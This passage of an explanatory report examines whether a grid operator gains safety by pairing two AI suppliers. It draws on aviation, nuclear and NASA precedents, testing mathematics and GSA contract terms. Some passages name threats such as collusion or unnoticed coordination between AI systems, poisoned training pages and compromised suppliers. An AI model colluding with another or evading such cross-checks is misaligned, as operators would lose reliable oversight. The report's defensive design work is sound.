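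Neither company has quantified how much its diversity helps, and Ashmore and colleagues conclude that designers cannot rely on it to prevent shared software failures. But they also describe a China Airlines A330 landing in Taipei in June 2020, when all three of its identical primary flight computers failed almost simultaneously, disabling the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had been used on more than 8.7 million flights without a similar failure.

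Airbus has also learned that keeping two designs different takes coordination. As the number of component makers shrank, its two design teams became more likely to choose the same part independently, so they now agree to use different ones. Rival AI suppliers are unlikely to compare their components and training data, and a third party can do it only with access to both designs.

### What American nuclear regulators accept

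A nuclear plant's protection system shuts down the reactor and starts emergency cooling when conditions become unsafe. It contains several copies of the same equipment, so a single software fault could disable all of them. Under the basic policy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set in 1993, an applicant must check, for each accident in the plant's safety analysis, whether such a fault could stop the protection from working. If it could, the applicant must provide a different means of doing the same job or keeping the plant safe another way, and explain why the same fault is unlikely to defeat it.

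This backup can be an existing control system of good enough quality, or an action by the plant's staff if they have time to take it. It does not have to come from another supplier or meet the full standard for safety equipment. The control room must also have displays and manual controls that are independent of the protection computers. Under NRC staff guidance, an applicant could rule out a shared software fault if the system had enough internal diversity or was simple enough for engineers to test every combination of inputs and internal states. Since 2023, applicants have also been able to use risk estimates to justify other measures.

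NRC guidance distinguishes diversity in design, equipment, function, signals, software and the people who do the work. If a coolant pump stops, for example, the main system might detect the falling flow, while a backup built from hard-wired relays detects the rising pressure. A software mistake in the flow calculation would not affect the backup.

The NRC is more sceptical about writing the same program twice. In its 2011 guide, which Ashmore and colleagues quote, it warns that programs written from the same requirements may not fail independently, as Knight and Leveson also found. An international group of nuclear regulators and their technical advisers acknowledges that the choice of methods still rests on engineering judgement, with limited support from research. Accidents that would test these backups are also very rare, so the rules are better evidence of what careful engineers trust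 than of how well the backups work.

### Conditions that AI suppliers lack

The table compares these three cases with a grid operator that buys from two AI suppliers.

| | Commercial Crew | Airliner computers | Nuclear protection | Two AI suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What makes the sources independent | Separate companies, capsules and rockets | Different processors and tools, and at Airbus different specifications | Different signals, equipment or human action | Separate companies, often with similar data and methods |
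| Who pays | NASA, and Boeing for its overruns | The aircraft maker and its customers | The plant owner and its customers | The grid operator and its customers |
| Stable versions | Yes, between approved changes | Yes, between approved changes | Yes, between approved changes | Only while the supplier keeps an old version available |
| Inspectable designs | In part | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| One authority sees both | Yes, NASA | Yes, the aviation regulator | Yes, the NRC | Usually not |

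*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* explains that aviation regulators approve flight computers and their software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine. This lets the same officials see how the main and secondary computers work together. AI suppliers sell general-purpose models to thousands of customers, and no comparable authority approves two of them as parts of one control room. Access to a supplier's data is also not enough by itself. NASA had a right to Boeing's simulator data but did not use it.

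### One supplier with a simple backup

An operator could instead use one supplier, spend the money saved on examining that supplier more closely, and rely on a simple backup without AI. On a power grid, the backup could be fixed limits on which lines may open, the power-flow calculation, and trained engineers with manual controls.

Part of the case for a second supplier comes from the mathematics of testing. If a system passes n realistic, independent tests, the operator can be 95% confident that it fails no more than 3/n of the time. This is because a system that fails at rate p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n.

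Suppose the operator can afford 300,000 tests. With one supplier, it can show a failure rate of at most one in 100,000. With two, it can run 150,000 requests through both systems for the same money and, if they never fail together, show a joint failure rate of at most one in 50,000, which is a weaker result. If neither system fails at all and the operator assumes a correlation of 0.4 between their failures, the limit improves to about one in 125,000, only slightly better than with one supplier. The pair may be much safer, but the operator cannot show it from these tests.

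A simple backup is also less likely to share an AI system's mistakes. If each supplier's system fails 1% of the time and their failures have a correlation of 0.4, B's system catches about 59% of A's harmful plans. Fixed limits that caught 60% would do slightly better. Engineers could also read every rule, and the limits would still work if an attacker had corrupted both suppliers.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, support using a simple backup. They argue that testing alone cannot show that dangerous failures are rare enough, and that engineers do not understand the inner workings of AI well enough to fill the gap. They would therefore trust AI as little as possible and guard it with simpler, conventional systems. But their argument also weakens the case for examining one supplier more deeply, because no amount of examination now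 gives the confidence an aircraft maker can have in its own conventional software. They add that some guards need AI themselves, for example to recognise other vehicles on a road, and list diversity as one way to reduce how much those guards must be trusted.

Aviation engineers are similarly cautious about AI. *The Past Shapes the Future* (Traverse, 2026) tentatively assigns assurance levels to three possible roles for AI in the cockpit, from adviser to emergency rescuer. It gives none of them the highest level, which Airbus applies to its flight-control software.

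The airliner and nuclear cases suggest that a backup should be simple. Airbus made its secondary computers simpler than its main ones. The A320 also has mechanical links to the rudder and the horizontal stabiliser, though Airbus does not count them towards its safety targets. According to FlightGlobal, the 777 has four mainly analogue control units alongside its three digital computers. The China Airlines crew stopped their aircraft with manual brakes, and the NRC requires manual controls in every control room.

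Commercial Crew is the best evidence against relying on one supplier. With only one, NASA would have had to pick a winner in 2014, and its overconfidence in Boeing suggests that it could easily have picked the wrong company. Examining Boeing more closely would have depended on NASA, the same agency that left the simulator data unused. NASA also had no simple substitute for a spacecraft. Because SpaceX was already flying, NASA could refuse to bring the crew home on Starliner without asking Russia for seats.

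However, a buyer that badly wants two suppliers may tolerate a weak one for too long. NASA's inspector general questioned $127.9 million in payments to Boeing, partly because NASA had authorised flights that might never happen. Starliner's helium leaks and propulsion failures remained unresolved as of March 2026, according to *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (Howell, 2026).

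A simple backup also has to work for as long as the main system is unavailable. Wilmore and Williams waited for months, and Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. Engineers could run a grid by hand for that long if the operator kept enough of them in practice, but an operator that had cut its staff because AI was doing the work might not manage a week. Fixed limits can only block bad switching plans, so that operator would still need a second system to write good ones.

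## How can a buyer design and test the arrangement?

A buyer should identify the failure it most wants to prevent, choose an arrangement and two suppliers suited to preventing it, and then test the two systems together. About 30,000 realistic cases without a joint failure would support a claim that the systems fail together on fewer than one request in 10,000. Testing cannot establish much lower rates, so a dangerous function also needs a simple check that uses no AI.

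### From a hazard to a pair of suppliers

The grid operator first describes the hazard precisely enough that engineers would recognise it if it happened. "AI failure" is too vague. "Both systems approve a plan that overloads a line" is a reason to use joint approval, while "the control room has no AI for an hour during a storm" is a reason to keep a second system on standby.

An operator that faces both hazards can use different arrangements for different tasks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a preprint about AI that writes, defends and attacks software, lists five things to consider before letting AI act alone: how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, how quickly someone must decide, how easily someone can check the result, and whether an attacker may be involved. A maintenance request for next week can wait for two approvals and an engineer. An overload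 during a storm may leave ten minutes to act, and a blocked decision could itself cause a blackout. The operator could therefore require joint approval for planned work and, in emergencies, let whichever system is running choose from plans that engineers approved in advance.

Next, the operator draws a dependency map for each possible pair and rejects any pair in which one shared component or one government could cause the hazard the operator named. Suppose A and B are American companies that rent computers in the same cloud region, and C is an open model that the operator would run itself. A and B are a poor pair for standby, because one breakdown or one government order could stop both. They might be acceptable for joint approval if nobody at the cloud company could alter both systems' answers. A and C don't share a cloud, but if C is much weaker, it will reject many good plans.

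These rejections come before any testing because a test would not reveal the problem. Two suppliers that share a login provider could pass every test case and still stop working at the same time if that provider fails.

### Counting joint failures

The operator tests joint approval with both systems disconnected from the real switches, sending each request to A's system and passing the resulting plan to B's. A joint failure is a harmful plan that B's system approves. The power-flow calculation can identify plans that overload a line, but engineers have to build other hazards, such as a crew at work, into some test cases and record the right answer beforehand.

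The operator can treat the pair as one system, so the earlier 95% upper bound of 3/n also applies to its joint failure rate. Supporting a claim that this rate is at most one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 independent cases without a joint failure. The operator doesn't have to estimate the failure correlation, because they can count joint failures directly.

A few joint failures raise the number of cases considerably.

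| Joint failures seen | 95% upper bound after 30,000 cases | Cases needed to support 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 6,300 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 4,800 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 2,900 | 105,000 |

The operator should fix the number of cases and the pass mark before testing starts. If it adds cases after every failure until the result looks acceptable, the bound no longer holds. A good pair can also fail the test by chance. A pair whose true joint failure rate is one in 30,000, a third of the claimed rate, has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 cases without a joint failure.

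A buyer can detect a bad pair much faster by testing it on hard cases than on everyday requests. In the earlier ice-storm example, hard requests made up 1% of the total, and both systems failed together on a quarter of them. Testing eleven hard cases would give about a 96% chance of seeing at least one joint failure, while it would take about 1,200 everyday requests to get a similar chance.

The bound also applies only to the kind of request the operator tested. Among 30,000 everyday requests, perhaps 300 would come from storms. If the pair never failed together on those, the operator could claim only that both fail together on fewer than one storm request in 100. Each kind of hard case therefore needs its own count. Most of these cases have to come from simulation, because an operator with 50 requests a day would see only about 180 hard ones a year.

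Simulated cases can be less independent than they look. If engineers make 100 variations of each of 300 storms, the systems may treat all the variations of one storm alike. The test would then provide about as much evidence as a number of independent cases closer to 300 than 30,000.

Ghanem proposes a cheaper way to find out whether two systems share blind spots. The operator shows B's system harmful plans, some from A's system and some written independently by engineers. Suppose B's system approves 30 of 100 plans from A's system but only 10 of 100 from the engineers. The ratio is 3, so harmful plans get past the pair three times as often as they would if the two systems' failures were independent. The harm in the engineers' plans has to be about as hard to spot as the harm in A's, or the ratio will mostly measure how obvious the harm in the engineers' plans is.

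### What testing cannot show

A rate of one in 10,000 may still be too high, because at 50 plans a day it would allow nearly two harmful plans a year. To show that the pair lets through fewer than one harmful plan every fifty years, the operator would need about 2.7 million test cases without a joint failure, which is as many as its control room would handle in 150 years.

The problem is worse for aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. With 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait an average of about 114 years for the first failure.

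Using several programs would get around this if their failures were independent. Suppose three programs each fail once in a million runs and vote once a second. Engineers could feasibly test each program to one in a million, then calculate, assuming independence, that the chance of a wrong majority in any given hour is about one in 100 million. But Butler and Finelli point out that without independence the chance could be anywhere between zero and about one in a hundred.

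Engineers also cannot test for independence when failures are this rare. In another of their examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the pair actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, a 100-year test would still have only about an 8% chance of showing a joint failure. Engineers who saw none might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. Although experiments like Knight and Leveson's can disprove independence, no experiment can prove it for systems that almost never fail.

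AI makes part of the testing easier because an operator can run many copies of a model at once. But the operator would still need millions of different, realistic cases with known right answers, which faster computers don't supply.

Butler and Finelli saw two options and found neither appealing. A buyer can accept a less demanding target, or stop relying on experiments to establish the figure. The grid operator can partly combine the two by claiming a failure rate no better than one in 10,000 for the two AI systems together and placing fixed limits behind them that engineers can read and analyse. If those limits blocked nine out of ten harmful plans that both systems had approved, one would get through about every five and a half years. The nine-in-ten figure has to be measured on plans that fooled both systems, because a limit that blocks most ordinary mistakes may miss the subtle ones.

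### When a supplier changes its model

Test results apply only to the two versions tested, because a new version of either system may share different mistakes with the other. A new filter can have the same effect, as when Anthropic's changes to Fable 5 sent some requests to an older model. The operator should record which model version produced each answer, and treat an unannounced change as the loss of that supplier until it has retested the pair.

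A buyer can ask for warning of model changes, as US federal purchasing rules do. A contract clause for large language models that handle government data took effect on 19 October 2026 at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Contractors must give 30 days' written notice before they add or replace a model, according to The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). If the developer retires a model, the contractor has five business days to pass on the news. Contractors must also report changes that weaken a model's safeguards or make its answers worse within seven days, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

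A private grid company isn't bound by the clause but could copy these terms. Thirty days would probably be enough for a retest. If each case takes a minute, 30,000 cases take about two days with ten running at once. If one case in twenty needs ten minutes of an engineer's time, four engineers would finish in less than two weeks.

The grid operator also needs the old version to keep running while it tests the new one. When a developer retires a model, the GSA clause requires the contractor to use its best efforts to provide the successor, but it doesn't guarantee that both versions will be available at the same time. The operator should ask for that guarantee in writing.

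Suppliers could also train on the test requests, and a pass would then mean little. The GSA clause forbids contractors to train on government data without permission, and a grid contract could place the same restriction on test cases. The buyer could also replace some of the cases before each retest.

### Settling disagreements and rehearsing a loss

Before the two systems first disagree, the operator has to decide who has the final say, how long that person has, and what happens if time runs out. An engineer with ten minutes might spend the first three looking at the plan and the live grid data before reading B's objection. Ghanem notes that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check. If the engineer can't decide in time, the control room could use one of the plans approved in advance.

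The GSA clause requires that people have practical ways to oversee a model and intervene. MeriTalk reports that when a system works in several steps, it must also summarize the steps it recorded, but need not explain its internal reasoning. On the grid, such a summary could show the engineer which line ratings a system had looked up.

An engineer who only settles disagreements never sees the mistakes that both systems approve, such as those caused by an outdated line rating in the operator's own records. Ghanem has people decide what the instructions should require, take responsibility for the outcome and keep the power to halt everything. Engineers should therefore check a random sample of the agreed plans, and the data behind them, as well as the disputed ones.

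Next, the operator rehearses losing A, losing B and losing both. A useful drill is unannounced and cuts the real connection. It shows whether the access keys work, whether B's copy of the grid data is current, and whether the engineers can still run the network by hand. Some drills should remove a shared component, such as the gateway, instead of a supplier.

After ten successful drills of the switch from A to B, the operator can be 95% confident only that switching fails less than 26% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 5% takes 59 successful drills, or more than a year of weekly ones. Even then, drills on quiet days would not show what happens when a storm hits and A's other customers are also moving to B.

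### Technical measures

The table matches the main measures to the problems they address.

| Measure | Helps most against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Different model origins | Shared mistakes, and hidden traits that pass between related models | Mistakes that come from the task, the instructions or common training text |
| Open model on the operator's own computers | Shared infrastructure, and orders to a supplier to stop | Orders to the operator, and flaws already in the model |
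| Simple rule-based limit | Shared mistakes, infiltration and collusion | Any hazard that the rules omit |
| Third voter | Deadlock, and an outage at one supplier | Anything that affects two of the three |
| Separate clouds and credentials | Shared infrastructure, and theft of both suppliers' keys at once | Flaws inside both models |
| Disclosure of subcontractors and government orders | Hidden common causes | Secret orders, and dependencies the supplier doesn't know about |
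| Portability and exit terms | Refusal or failure by one supplier | Both suppliers stopping at once |
| Separate auditors | Capture | One political authority over both auditors |
| Rewards for reporting | Collusion between the companies | Coordination between AI systems that nobody has noticed |

The simple limit should usually come first, because it doesn't depend on either supplier's model. Ghanem makes a similar case for conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs, but only for the kinds of fault those methods cover. Likewise, a limit on line loading would not stop a plan that endangers a crew.

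Choosing models with different origins is harder than choosing different companies. According to Ghanem, models from different companies usually have different training procedures and may have different base models, but their training data typically still overlap. The operator can look for such overlap by planting harmless text where both companies might collect it, such as a few web pages about an invented substation, and then asking each new model version about it. If both models answer correctly, someone else could reach both with poisoned pages. A model that can't answer correctly may still have been trained on the pages.

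Adding a third system and following the majority can settle a dispute, but it may let more harm through than requiring two systems to both approve. To get the rate of wrong majorities, Butler and Finelli's formula adds the joint failure rates of the three possible pairs, then subtracts twice the rate at which all three fail. Suppose each pair fails together on 0.41% of requests and all three on 0.3%. The majority is then wrong on 0.63% of requests, compared with 0.41% when two systems must both approve. A third system is more useful if the operator uses it only when one of the others is down.

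Running an open model on the operator's own computers and using separate clouds both protect mainly against outages and orders to stop, and do little about errors. Separate credentials lose much of their value if one administrator holds both sets, because a thief then needs to deceive only that person.

### Contract terms and outside checks

Disclosures from suppliers help the operator complete its dependency map. According to MeriTalk, the GSA clause requires contractors to say whether a model has been changed at a foreign government's request or to meet its rules. This would reveal some forms of coercion, but only by foreign governments, so a grid operator should also ask about orders from its own government. A contract cannot override a law that forbids a supplier to reveal an order.

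Companies argued over how far down the supply chain such duties should reach. In the summer of 2026, Palantir, which sells AI platforms that run other companies' models, objected to being responsible for models it doesn't control (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia objected that the draft clause also put duties on developers of open models who might never see government data. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called it unworkable to put such duties on developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

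GSA largely accepted this argument. The final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). That limit makes sense for protecting data but is too narrow for judging independence. A labelling contractor that taught both models the same mistake would probably never have handled the buyer's data. The operator therefore needs to ask each supplier who helped build its model and who receives the operator's requests, then compare the two suppliers' lists.

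The rules also narrow the choice of countries. GSA's first draft, in March 2026, would have banned AI components from outside the United States. Under the final clause, contractors are to maximise their use of systems that are developed and run in the United States and protected from foreign control. This reduces the risk that a foreign government will interfere, but makes it harder to pair suppliers under two different governments. Contractors don't have to pass down the foreign-control terms for fully open models, whose code, training data and weights are all public. The exception doesn't cover models with only public weights, FedScoop reports.

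The clause does more to prevent lock-in. Contractors must help move government data to another service in standard formats, and must not impose restrictions that seriously hinder the move. The Legal 500 connects this to a White House budget office memorandum against dependence on one seller, and advises planning the exit before signing. More than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, argued in a July letter that open-weight models also prevent lock-in, because customers can run them on their own computers. The companies had an interest in the outcome, but the June order against Anthropic supports their argument.

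A buyer needs more than its exported data to switch from A to B. B's system needs its own instructions, connections and tests, and any special training that A's model received may not transfer. The GSA clause normally requires contractors to delete custom versions of a model when the contract ends, so the buyer should have B working before A's contract ends.

Another federal clause, reproduced in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), limits a supplier's ability to withdraw. The supplier cannot suspend the government's rights on its own unless the contract allows it, and must keep working while a dispute goes through the legal process. The AI clause lets the government suspend its use of a model at any time. A private operator is unlikely to win such one-sided terms, but it could ask for several months' notice before either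 supplier leaves. That promise would not bind a government that ordered the supplier to stop, and would give little protection if the supplier went bankrupt.

A powerful buyer can also use contract terms to make its suppliers more alike. GSA dropped an early draft's demand for a licence to use AI "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). But the final clause lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, worries that officials could use this vague phrase to exclude suppliers. If both suppliers adjusted their models to pass the same test, the models might share new blind spots.

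The Legal 500 notes that contractors can support their checks on subcontractors with existing audits and certificates. This saves work, but two suppliers could rely on the same auditor. A grid operator should therefore ask for separate auditors and, if possible, choose and pay them itself.

The GSA clause gives contractors 72 hours to report their own serious violations once they know of them. To discourage collusion, the operator would also need to reward each supplier for reporting the other's defects. It should pay only for defects that its own engineers can reproduce, so that neither supplier gains from false reports about its rival.
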